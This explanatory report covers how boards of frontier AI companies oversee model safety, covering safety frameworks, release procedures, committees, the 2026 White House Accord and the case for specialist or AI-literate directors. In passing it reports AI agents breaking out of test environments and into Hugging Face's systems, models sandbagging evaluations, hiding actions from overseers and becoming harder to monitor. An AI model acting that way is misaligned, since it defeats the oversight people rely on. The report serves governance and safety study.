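# What directors of frontier AI companies need to know to challenge management on safety

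## What the board of a frontier AI company decides on safety

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each answers to a board of directors, either its own or its parent company's. The board is a small group that meets several times a year and supervises the executives who run the business.

Staff at frontier AI companies do most of the testing used to decide whether a new model is safe to release, so the board is the last group inside the company that can check the staff's conclusions. Checking them takes some understanding of the evidence. People disagree about how much understanding is needed and which directors need it.

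### The board and its committees

A board's strongest power is to hire and dismiss the chief executive and set the terms of the job. It also approves the company's main policies and oversees risk, which means asking what could go badly wrong and whether management has it under control. Directors don't run the company, train models or write the tests, and many have other jobs. Nearly everything they know about a model comes from reports that management has written or commissioned.

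To reduce that dependence, companies appoint independent directors (non-executive directors, in Britain), who are not executives and have no material tie to the company. Their job includes constructive challenge, which means questioning management's proposals and testing the evidence behind them to improve a decision or stop it. This can range from asking for a missing number to refusing to approve a launch.

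Boards hand detailed work to committees. A committee is a small group of directors with its own chair and a written charter, which lists what the group oversees and what it may demand to see. The most familiar example is the audit committee, which reviews the accounts with outside auditors, often without executives present, and reports to the full board.

OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* described the company's Safety and Security Committee as an independent board committee that company leaders would brief on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can also halt a release. Its members at the time included a machine-learning professor as chair, the chief executive of a technology company, a retired US Army general and a former corporate general counsel.

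### How a model gets from testing to release

Most of what a board reviews on safety refers back to a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The framework sets thresholds, the levels of capability at which extra safeguards become necessary. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring users, and tightening security around the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which anyone who copies them can use to run it). Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards.

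OpenAI is a useful example because it has published its procedure in some detail. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, with two thresholds for each. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the "Critical" level could open up unprecedented new routes. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

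The procedure starts with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Staff first run automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available supporting software, to try to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better way to draw it out. Staff compile the scores, and anything that affects how to read them, into a Capabilities Report.

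The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders. They can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or they can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve laboratory studies or outside experts attacking the model. The group makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment, which considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains once they are in place (the residual risk). OpenAI separates harm caused by malicious users from harm that a misaligned model causes on its own account. For malicious users, the company might claim that the model resists attempts to get around its refusals, or that monitoring would catch the user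 in time. For a misaligned model, it might claim that the model cannot act alone, or that human and AI overseers would detect and stop it.

The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, further testing of the safeguards, or stronger safeguards and different conditions. OpenAI's leadership receives the recommendation and makes the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve developers' policies, notes that leadership can also decide without the group's participation.

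The board gets involved at the end of the process. Its safety committee may examine how decisions are made, demand reports and review the decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

By the time a safety recommendation reaches the board, other people have chosen what to test, judged how hard the testers tried, decided whether a threshold was crossed and estimated the remaining risk. A director who reads only the recommendation sees none of these choices, and any of them could be wrong in a way that makes the conclusion look sounder than it is.

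Some of the choices also depend on what rivals do. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The judgment about overall risk is the hardest of these, because OpenAI cannot settle it by testing its own model.

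OpenAI's directors now need to know a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It runs alongside the older policy and sorts risks into three numbered tiers. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Staff must document why the remaining risk is acceptable and when that justification might no longer hold. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so directors need to ask which definition an assurance relies on.

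### What other developers have put in writing

Few developers give the board as clear a role in the process as OpenAI does. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

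On a strict count, two of the twelve developers had a board-level risk committee in writing, though Stelling and colleagues count three. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on board oversight. The third company, Anthropic, scored 25%, and Stelling and colleagues write that it lacks a designated risk committee. Anthropic's board approved the safety framework and received the reports on capabilities and safeguards, but the framework did not assign this work to a particular group of directors. The other nine developers scored 10% or below.

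Anthropic's arrangement differs from OpenAI's in other ways. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, the reports went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties included approving training and release decisions. These two then shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. No other company in the study had described a clear oversight body like the trust outside its board.

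Amazon's written reporting procedure went only as far as senior management. Staff who found that a model exceeded a critical threshold would report it to the head of model development, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Naver instead gave the final decision, on paper, to its board or a risk committee. But it scored only 10% for having a structured way to report risks to senior management and the board, so its directors had no clear way to get the evidence.

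These scores are based on written commitments. A company may do more or less than its framework promises, and it may have a committee that the framework doesn't mention. Companies also revise these policies often. Still, outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of it.

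### What the EU and the White House ask of boards

In the European Union, this pressure comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

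The commitment on responsibility for risk, the part relevant to boards, requires companies that sign up to define who is responsible for managing severe risks at each level of the organization. Oversight belongs with the board in its supervisory role or with another suitable independent body, and a company can assign it to a board committee. The company's governing bodies must also oversee whether the people responsible get adequate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on this chapter and divides the subject into defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture.

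Directors can use the provision on resources without technical training, by asking whether the safety team had the people, time and computing power to do the tests properly. The Code remains optional, since a company can show compliance by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering a recall.

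The nearest equivalent in the United States is a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI. The six companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

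The Accord has four layers, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out close to the original wording:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into technical systems.
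2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that faults get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The clause about breaking into systems came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

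The Accord creates no legal duty. Business Standard noted that it also sets no common auditor or testing method, which leaves much to each company. For most signatories, though, the fourth layer went well beyond what they had previously put in writing. The scores below, from the twelve-framework study, show how fully each signatory's framework covered two of the four layers and how it scored overall on risk governance.

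| Company | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Risk governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| Nvidia | 10% or below | 0% | 23% |
| xAI | 10% or below | 10% | 16% |
| Meta | 10% or below | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or below | 10% | 12% |

OpenAI's written rules set up the strongest board committee of the six companies but gave internal audit no role. The committee therefore depended on reports from the people whose work it was overseeing and on whatever outside testing the company arranged.

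The signatories agreed to deadlines on 3 December 2026, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. (The White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI, which had signed.) According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on boards is softer, as each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance with the Accord.

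A committee that meets early in January may therefore be reviewing compliance with standards that its company has not finished writing. Its task is also narrow, because directors can confirm that the company has hired an auditor and formed a team without asking whether the tests were any good. The signatories promised that the committee would be independent, but none of the four layers covers what its members should know.

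### The skills in question

Five kinds of knowledge come up repeatedly in discussions of what these directors need, and each helps with a different weak point in the release process. Machine-learning literacy helps a director judge whether testers drew out a model's full ability. Skill in reading evaluations and interpretability evidence (research into a model's internal workings) helps a director judge whether a model that passed its tests is as safe as it looks. Knowledge of information security helps a director judge whether outsiders could steal the weights and whether a model could get out of its test environment. National-security experience helps a director judge who might try to steal the weights and how. The fifth is judgment about rare catastrophes, which a director needs when management asks the board to accept a residual risk that has never materialized.

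There are four main views on how a board should get the expertise to challenge management on safety. The first is that it should appoint specialists, such as safety researchers. The second is that every director should know enough to follow the evidence and notice an evasive answer. The third is that the board should rely on experienced generalists who question well and bring in outside experts when they need them. The fourth is that access to information and the power to act on it should come before skill, because a director who lacks either will achieve little, however much they know.

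## The case for technical specialists on the board

Supporters of specialists argue that management knows things about its models that the board doesn't, which economists call an information asymmetry. Staff spend months with a model before directors hear about it, and they know which tests they ran, which they abandoned and which results surprised them. This gives management an advantage even when everyone is honest, because staff who have worked around a weakness for a long time may stop mentioning it. Directors with no background in the field can ask hard questions and still not know whether the answers are good.

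A specialist director is someone who made their career in the field the board has to oversee. At a frontier AI company, that might be an AI safety researcher, someone who has run evaluations, or a security expert.

### Knowing which question to ask

Safety claims are often weak because nobody did some of the necessary work, and directors can notice what is missing only if they know what thorough work would have included. If management claims that a model resists attempts to get around its refusals, for example, any director can ask whether staff tested this. The answer will probably be yes, even if the tests were inadequate.

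Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can ask more detailed questions about safety testing. In 2023 his research team developed automated methods for bypassing language models' safeguards, according to OpenAI (2024). Someone who has built such an attack would want to know whether the testers used automated search or only typed prompts by hand, how long they let the search run, and whether they adapted it to the defense being tested. Management could truthfully report that the safeguards held even if the testing was weak in all three respects.

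Specialist knowledge also helps directors question claims about monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists monitoring as a layer of protection alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment). One way to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, the working that it writes out before it answers. But models differ in how much of their reasoning appears there. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). If management said "we monitor the model", a director who knows the field would ask how easy it is to monitor compared with the last one. A generalist could ask this too, but only after being told that models can become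 harder to monitor.

Specialists can also read the results behind a summary, which may say only that a model scored zero on a dangerous task. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused or deliberately underperformed, or the testing software may have failed. A researcher who reads a sample of the transcripts has a fair chance of telling these apart.

Staff also find it easier to talk to a director who knows their subject. Doubts about a test are often technical, and they tend to get lost when someone has to translate them for a lay audience. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, had worked on agreements between companies to keep models monitorable, and Korbak and colleagues write that he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives. This is the researchers' own account of a disputed episode, and they don't name the directors. They also say the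 dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and even a director who understands the subject learns little if staff keep quiet.

Specialists may have their largest effect before a board meeting starts. Managers who expect a director to ask for transcripts have a reason to put the caveats in the report themselves, because a director who catches an exaggeration will doubt their next claim. If nobody on the board could catch it, managers would risk nothing by exaggerating. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens, since the only evidence would be more careful reports.

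### Giving experts a vote

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal for a board of experts. The proposal is for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The board would consist of technical experts with binding authority.

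The project's staff would have to bring this board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. They would do so before and after the main training run, before staff could use the model internally, and before the model got access to more systems or data. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

If staff had to show that a model is safe, the board could refuse approval without proving that it is dangerous. This works only if directors can tell a complete argument from an incomplete one. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and she concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. Directors who couldn't see for themselves where the argument was incomplete would have to judge it by how confident the presenters seemed.

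She also wants the experts to be full members, so that their role is "meaningful rather than tokenistic". As a warning, she cites the Interim Committee, which advised the US president on nuclear energy in 1945. Four physicists advised it, but they were not full members and the committee did not have to follow their recommendations.

Two later nuclear bodies separate expertise from authority. Members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board must by law be respected experts in nuclear safety, but the Department of Energy can reject the board's recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets binding policy, but its founding law requires no particular qualifications of its five commissioners. Hastings-Woodhouse would combine the safety board's expertise with the commission's authority.

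Her model does not transfer directly to a company. She would limit the expert board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategy to others, but a company's directors also have to deal with finance, strategy and the choice of chief executive. The nearest equivalent is a safety committee with technical members and the power to stop a release.

### Why OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano

OpenAI's committee has moved in this direction since it began. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year, four directors led it, including chief executive Sam Altman, and none was a safety researcher. The committee's technical experts were OpenAI employees. In June, OpenAI (2024) added Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, for his cybersecurity experience. Kolter joined in August, and the company called him an "invaluable technical director".

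Paul Christiano's appointment is the closest to what supporters of specialists have in mind. On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added him to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, studying how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government.

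The Foundation gave technical judgment as one reason for choosing him. It also described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". A résumé is much better evidence of expertise than of willingness to disagree.

Christiano's statement, published the same day, is some evidence of the second. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there is now a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term, and gave rough probabilities for it. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and because he hoped to provide expertise at a critical moment.

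Christiano's reasons show how a specialist can bring independent judgment to the board. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. Christiano has his own forecast, anywhere from several months to several years, so he does not have to rely on the company's. He also objects to the industry's basic practice of training AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which he thinks could lead them to undermine human control and hide that they have done so. He thinks recent incidents suggest that the danger is no longer only theoretical. A director who holds this view has good reason to ask management how the company's agents behave when the rewarded action differs from the intended one.

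Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. His statement discourages people from treating a specialist's presence on a board as proof that the company is safe.

The appointment is limited evidence for the specialist view. Companies routinely praise new directors, and the Foundation's reasons for appointing Christiano don't show what he has changed since he joined. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His influence there depends on the committee and on the Foundation's control of the company.

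### The complaint about Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust started with AI safety specialists and then lost them. Anthropic described the five initial trustees as having expertise in AI safety and national security, among other fields (Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). They included Christiano and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, counted them as the trust's two AI safety experts and worried that other AI safety experts had not replaced them.

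Two years later the trustees included Richard Fontaine, a national-security expert, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post thought this group might represent foreign policy and economic disruption well, but loss of control over AI less so. In October 2026 Anthropic added Christopher Stubbs, a former dean of science at Harvard who has spent his career weighing experimental evidence, but in physics. He belonged to one of the teams that discovered the accelerating expansion of the universe (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*).

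Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, read the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he wrote that the company's trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". However, the summary of the prospectus in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise.

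Anthropic can reasonably defend its choice of trustees, because the trust's main power is to elect and remove directors, which takes judgment about people more than about test results. Anthropic also says it chooses trustees for expertise across a wide range of areas. Someone who has run a central bank has dealt firsthand with rare and severe crises, which few AI researchers have done.

The defense is weaker where the trust does more than elect directors. According to CNA, it also advises Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI risks. Even when it only elects directors, trustees need to be able to tell which candidates could challenge management on safety. They could ask outside experts, but they would need to know which experts to trust. The company's coming stock market listing makes the question more pressing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs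 to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the whole arrangement.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that few people qualify. Christiano helped oversee Anthropic, moved to the government's AI safety institute, and now helps oversee OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals. He is still a senior adviser at the institute's successor, where he will recuse himself from anything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses some of his time on the work he knows best. Matheny left Anthropic's trust to avoid similar conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work.

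There are many machine-learning professors, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a publication record does not prove someone can assess catastrophic risk. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the field. She would look instead to independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, government evaluators, and people who test defense technology. That widens the pool, but some of these groups also examine AI companies from the outside. METR, for instance, worked with OpenAI to investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Recruiting from such groups may give a board a good director but weaken an independent check on AI companies.

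Technical knowledge also goes out of date, sometimes within a year or two. Before they joined OpenAI, the three dismissed researchers helped start a paper that presented chain-of-thought monitoring as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. By October 2026 they were reporting that monitorability was degrading, and one of them had already investigated why it had dropped in OpenAI's Astra models. A director who learned the subject from that paper and then stopped reading would trust the method too much.

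Supporters can reply that some technical knowledge stays useful longer than any particular result. Someone who has run experiments knows how tests go wrong and whom to ask about a new method. Generalists' knowledge also goes out of date, and they may be slower to notice. This reply is strongest for specialists who still do research, but they often have the closest ties to the industry, which can make it harder to find one who is fully independent. Kolter, for example, was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a startup specializing in AI safety and security, when he joined OpenAI's board.

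Expertise is also narrow. Kolter's research is mainly on safety, alignment and robustness (how well a model holds up against inputs designed to make it fail). This work doesn't qualify him to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, or how a foreign intelligence service might steal model weights. Both matter to a board whose company tracks biological and cyber risks.

The usual way to cover several technical fields is to appoint several specialists, as OpenAI has done with Kolter, Nakasone and Christiano. Between them they cover machine learning, cybersecurity and alignment, but OpenAI did not give biology as a reason for appointing any of them. A specialist may know enough about testing in general to spot a poor experiment in another field, but probably not one whose flaws only a biologist would recognize. If each field has only one specialist, the other directors may defer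 to that person.

The hardest objection to answer is that specialists may share their field's assumptions. Christiano disagrees with OpenAI about how well the industry is managing risk, but he shares the company's belief that AI could soon automate AI research, and he cites its chief scientist with approval. If that belief is wrong, another director is more likely to say so.

The choice of specialist can also influence the conclusion. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, published machine-learning researchers tend to see less risk and expect slower progress than people who work directly on safety, while researchers at AI companies expect AGI sooner than academics do. Similarly, the four physicists who advised the Interim Committee reached a consensus on using the atomic bomb against Japan that many Manhattan Project scientists rejected, some of them in petitions and reports. A committee that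 heard only from those four would have received expert advice without learning how divided the experts were.

Boards can reduce this problem by choosing specialists who disagree with one another, including at least one from outside the companies and the research groups around them. That takes more seats and makes the small pool of candidates a more serious constraint.

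## The case for AI literacy in every director

Even on a board with several specialists, the other directors vote on the same decisions. Supporters of board literacy want every director to understand the evidence, though not to be able to run an evaluation. They argue that specialists are much less useful when no other director understands them.

### Why an informed committee is not enough

Directors decide as a group, and each shares responsibility for the result. Under the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, which the World Economic Forum's *Competitive Strategy* applies to AI, board members should act "on a fully informed basis" and with due diligence and care. This standard applies to every director, including those who joined for their knowledge of finance or law.

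The risk directors run by being uninformed depends on the country. In Australia the corporate regulator, ASIC, can itself take directors to court over governance failures. ASIC's speech *It's tough being a director* contrasts this with Britain and the United States. The largest frontier AI companies are American, so their directors have less reason than Australian directors to fear a regulator's lawsuit over something they failed to understand.

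A safety committee can do the detailed work, but other directors often have to act on its findings. Suppose the committee reports that staff put too little effort into drawing out a model's abilities during testing, and recommends delaying the release by two months. Every director understands what two months of lost sales would cost. To weigh that against the benefit of waiting, they need to know why a model may score low on a weak test and still have the ability being tested. Directors who don't know this may treat the warning as a technical quibble, or side with whichever colleague sounds more certain.

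This is less of a problem at OpenAI, whose committee can halt a release itself. But a full board usually approves the budget and decides whether to keep the chief executive, and both decisions affect safety. The problem is greater where no committee reads the evidence first, as in the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored.

Relying on one expert can also make the other directors less careful. A technology commission set up by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body, warned that boards might lean on one person to meet duties that belong to all directors (summarized in Kenny and Denzel, *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*, 2024). It suggested that before recruiting an expert, boards ask whether all directors should learn the subject instead, and whether adding an expert would create an expectation of seats for other specialties.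 Heidrick & Struggles, a firm that recruits directors, similarly warns in *AI focus* (2025) that a single expert risks "letting others off the hook".

Literacy shared across the board also outlasts any one appointment. When Anthropic's trust lost its two AI safety specialists, it lost whatever they hadn't taught the other trustees. One member of the NACD commission described a board where directors who weren't on the technology committee routinely chose to sit in on its meetings. Directors of a frontier AI company could do the same with its safety committee, without adding seats.

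Directors who understand AI can also question their specialist colleagues. If they knew roughly what forecasts of automated AI research are based on, they could ask Christiano what evidence would change his mind, and would be less likely to accept his forecast just because he made it.

### What directors are supposed to learn

Several organizations have published advice on what this knowledge should include. The Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Human Technology Institute, a university research center, wrote *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* in 2024 and revised it in June 2026. NACD followed its 2024 commission with a guide specific to AI, *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025). The oldest is the World Economic Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership*, a set of learning modules for boards published in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT.

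Sources disagree about how much every director needs to know about AI. AICD wants each to have a "minimum viable understanding", enough to ask the right questions, make informed strategic decisions and ensure proper oversight. A board that falls short can train its directors, recruit new ones or set up an advisory committee of experts. Sandlin and colleagues also want all directors to have foundational knowledge, and Kenny and Denzel add that each board should define proficiency for its own business. The World Economic Forum is less demanding. It strongly recommends the ethics module to everyone and advises reading the rest, but lets directors focus on topics that match their board assignments. A member of the audit committee could therefore skip cybersecurity, which would be a serious gap at a company whose model weights others want to steal.

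All three wrote mainly for companies that use AI. AICD names Anthropic and Google as outside developers whose models other organizations depend on. The table compares the main topics and how much each would help directors check safety claims at a company that builds frontier models.

| Topic | AICD | Sandlin and colleagues | World Economic Forum | Use on a frontier AI board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
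| Basic knowledge of AI | Every director | Every director | Ethics for all, other topics by role | High |
| Independent checks on management | External assurance or audit | Outside experts, and reporting that management doesn't control | Audit module | High |
| AI agents | Limits on tasks and access, logs of actions | No separate topic | No separate module | High |
| Cybersecurity | Rapid patching, penetration testing, red-teaming | Data protection and access | Separate module | Partial |
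| Outside AI suppliers | Vendor checks and contracts | Vendor assessment | No separate module | Low |
| Staff use of unapproved AI tools | Usage policy and monitoring | Audit of tools in use | No separate module | Low |
| Return on AI spending | Separate part of the guide | Share of pilots that reach production | Strategy modules | Low |

Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which the people under oversight set its terms. This could easily happen when a frontier AI developer prepares a release. A director who has learned to look for it would ask who decided what to test and whether anyone outside the release team could have changed that decision.

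The AICD guide is the strongest on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. It warns that an agent may misinterpret its goal or pursue it in ways nobody authorized, and that errors can build up unnoticed when agents work around the clock. It recommends that organizations decide which tasks an agent may do, limit what it can read or change, and log its actions. These recommendations suggest sensible questions for OpenAI's directors after the Hugging Face incident, although the guide doesn't deal with an agent that hides what it is doing.

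The advice on suppliers helps much less, because a frontier AI company is the supplier. AICD tells boards to find out what testing a vendor's product has undergone and to secure the right to test it themselves. A frontier developer's directors could use this to see what their customers' boards will want to know, but they would still have to judge the tests. Advice on returns is also of little use for safety. Sandlin and colleagues suggest that companies might realistically expect 15 to 25% of pilot projects to reach production.

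Some of the advice could make directors worse at checking safety claims. Sandlin and colleagues say it is a warning sign when staff describe AI projects in technical terms without clear business outcomes, and AICD tells directors to expect reports without unnecessary technical language. That is reasonable at a bank, but at a frontier AI company the technical detail may include the caveat that changes the conclusion, such as how long testers spent trying to get past the model's refusals.

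Kenny and Denzel also list the ability to "enable and not impede progress by the management team" as an attribute of proficient directors. They report a commissioner's view that board meetings are not the place to test management unduly, but they want boards to test management's assumptions and let people ask questions without penalty. At many companies, a timid board is a greater risk than an obstructive one. A board with the power to stop a dangerous release needs directors who are willing to impede progress, and those directors could score lower for it in a skills assessment based on this list.

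Others' accounts of the commission's work also show optimism about technology. The World Economic Forum's *Technology trends that show why business leaders must embrace risk* (2025) credits the commission with the view that today's greatest technology risk is failing to take risks. Kenny and Denzel say only that several commissioners thought taking no technology risk was itself a risk.

Neither the Australian guide nor NACD's covers capability thresholds, elicitation, the security of model weights, or models that behave differently when they recognize a test. A frontier AI board would have to prepare its own training on these topics, starting with the company's safety framework. Its directors might need to explain in their own words what each threshold means, why a test result is only a lower bound on a model's ability, and who can overrule the safety team.

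The frameworks also give directors little help recognizing a weak answer. Katherine Boiciuc, a technology executive at the consultancy EY, addresses this more directly in *A practical guide to AI fluency for emerging directors* (Efrat, 2026). She describes fluency as knowing what good looks like and noticing when you aren't getting it, and compares it to driving a car without knowing how to build one. The comparison is less reassuring at a frontier AI company, where the staff who build the systems also design the measurements that directors see, so directors there also need some idea of whether those measurements are reliable.

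Using AI every day doesn't teach this either. Boiciuc thinks personal use makes a director "harder to bluff", and it probably does for claims about ordinary products. But directors mostly see the public version of a model, after safety training, and the version that OpenAI's staff use for capability tests may do things they have never seen.

AICD also warns directors against letting AI-generated summaries replace their own reading of board papers. Directors who find a safety report hard to follow might be the most tempted to rely on a summary. At a frontier AI company, they might ask the company's own model to summarize a report on that model's safety.

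### How much boards know about AI

Surveys on this subject mostly measure something other than knowledge. The table gives the question and result for five of them.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACD, 2025, in Sandlin and colleagues | 211 public-company directors | Which AI oversight activities has your board performed? | 62% set aside agenda time, 25% added AI to committee charters, 23% assessed how AI might disrupt the company, 21% audited where the company uses AI |
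| NACD, 2025, in Sandlin and colleagues | 237 directors | What is the biggest barrier to adopting AI? | 32% said uncertainty about returns |
| Human Technology Institute, late 2025, in AICD | 419 Australian directors, executives and other decision-makers | Who is primarily responsible for safe, lawful and responsible AI? | 52.9% named the chief executive, 21.8% the board (more than one answer allowed) |
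| Heidrick & Struggles, 2024 | AI and data officers, number not given | Does your board know enough to respond effectively to presentations on AI? | 38% said mostly or to a large extent |
| Deloitte, 2023, in DiLorenzo, Abrash and colleagues (2024), in *The tech-forward boardroom* | Organizations worldwide, number not given | Does any director have experience in a technology leadership role? | 67% said yes, up from 56% in 2020 |

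Most of the boards in the NACD survey had made time for AI, but far fewer had done anything more specific. With 211 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the differences between 21%, 23% and 25% mean little. Putting AI on an agenda also takes very little knowledge, and a board could do everything on the list without understanding any of it.

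Deloitte's figures measure career history, and a board counts as experienced if one member qualifies. That member may have run a retailer's computer systems and never seen a model evaluation.

The Heidrick & Struggles figure comes closest to measuring knowledge, and it relies on officers' ratings of directors rather than directors' ratings of themselves. The officers had presented to these boards, or at least knew how such presentations went. But they were judging how well directors responded to the officers' own work, and some may have blamed the board for a poor presentation. The survey dates from 2024, and the technology has changed a great deal since then.

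Asking directors to rate themselves would not be much better. People who know little about a subject often can't tell how much they are missing, and people who know a lot can underrate themselves. Directors also interpret the question differently. A retailer's director who understands its chatbot can truthfully claim a good knowledge of AI, but a director of a frontier AI company might give the same answer without knowing what matters there. Self-ratings could rise because directors have learned something, or only because they have heard the terms more often.

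A more informative test would be to give directors a safety summary with an important omission and count how many ask about it. Even then, results from ordinary companies would not transfer easily to frontier AI boards. There are only a handful of these boards, so a survey of a few hundred directors may include nobody who sits on one.

Many of the organizations that report a knowledge gap also sell ways to close it. NACD's page for the recommendations in its *2024 Report of the Blue Ribbon Commission* advertises discounted places on its paid class in technology oversight. AICD points readers to a fluency course it runs with Deloitte and the University of Sydney. McKinsey's *The board’s role in managing emerging AI risks* reports a discussion the consultancy held with NACD and lists better AI fluency in boardrooms among four priorities.

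This gives them a reason to choose questions that reveal a gap and to recommend training for everyone, though it doesn't make their figures false. Heidrick & Struggles has the opposite incentive because it earns fees by finding directors, so its warning against relying on a single expert is somewhat more persuasive than the same warning from an organization that sells courses.

### Whether training produces judgment

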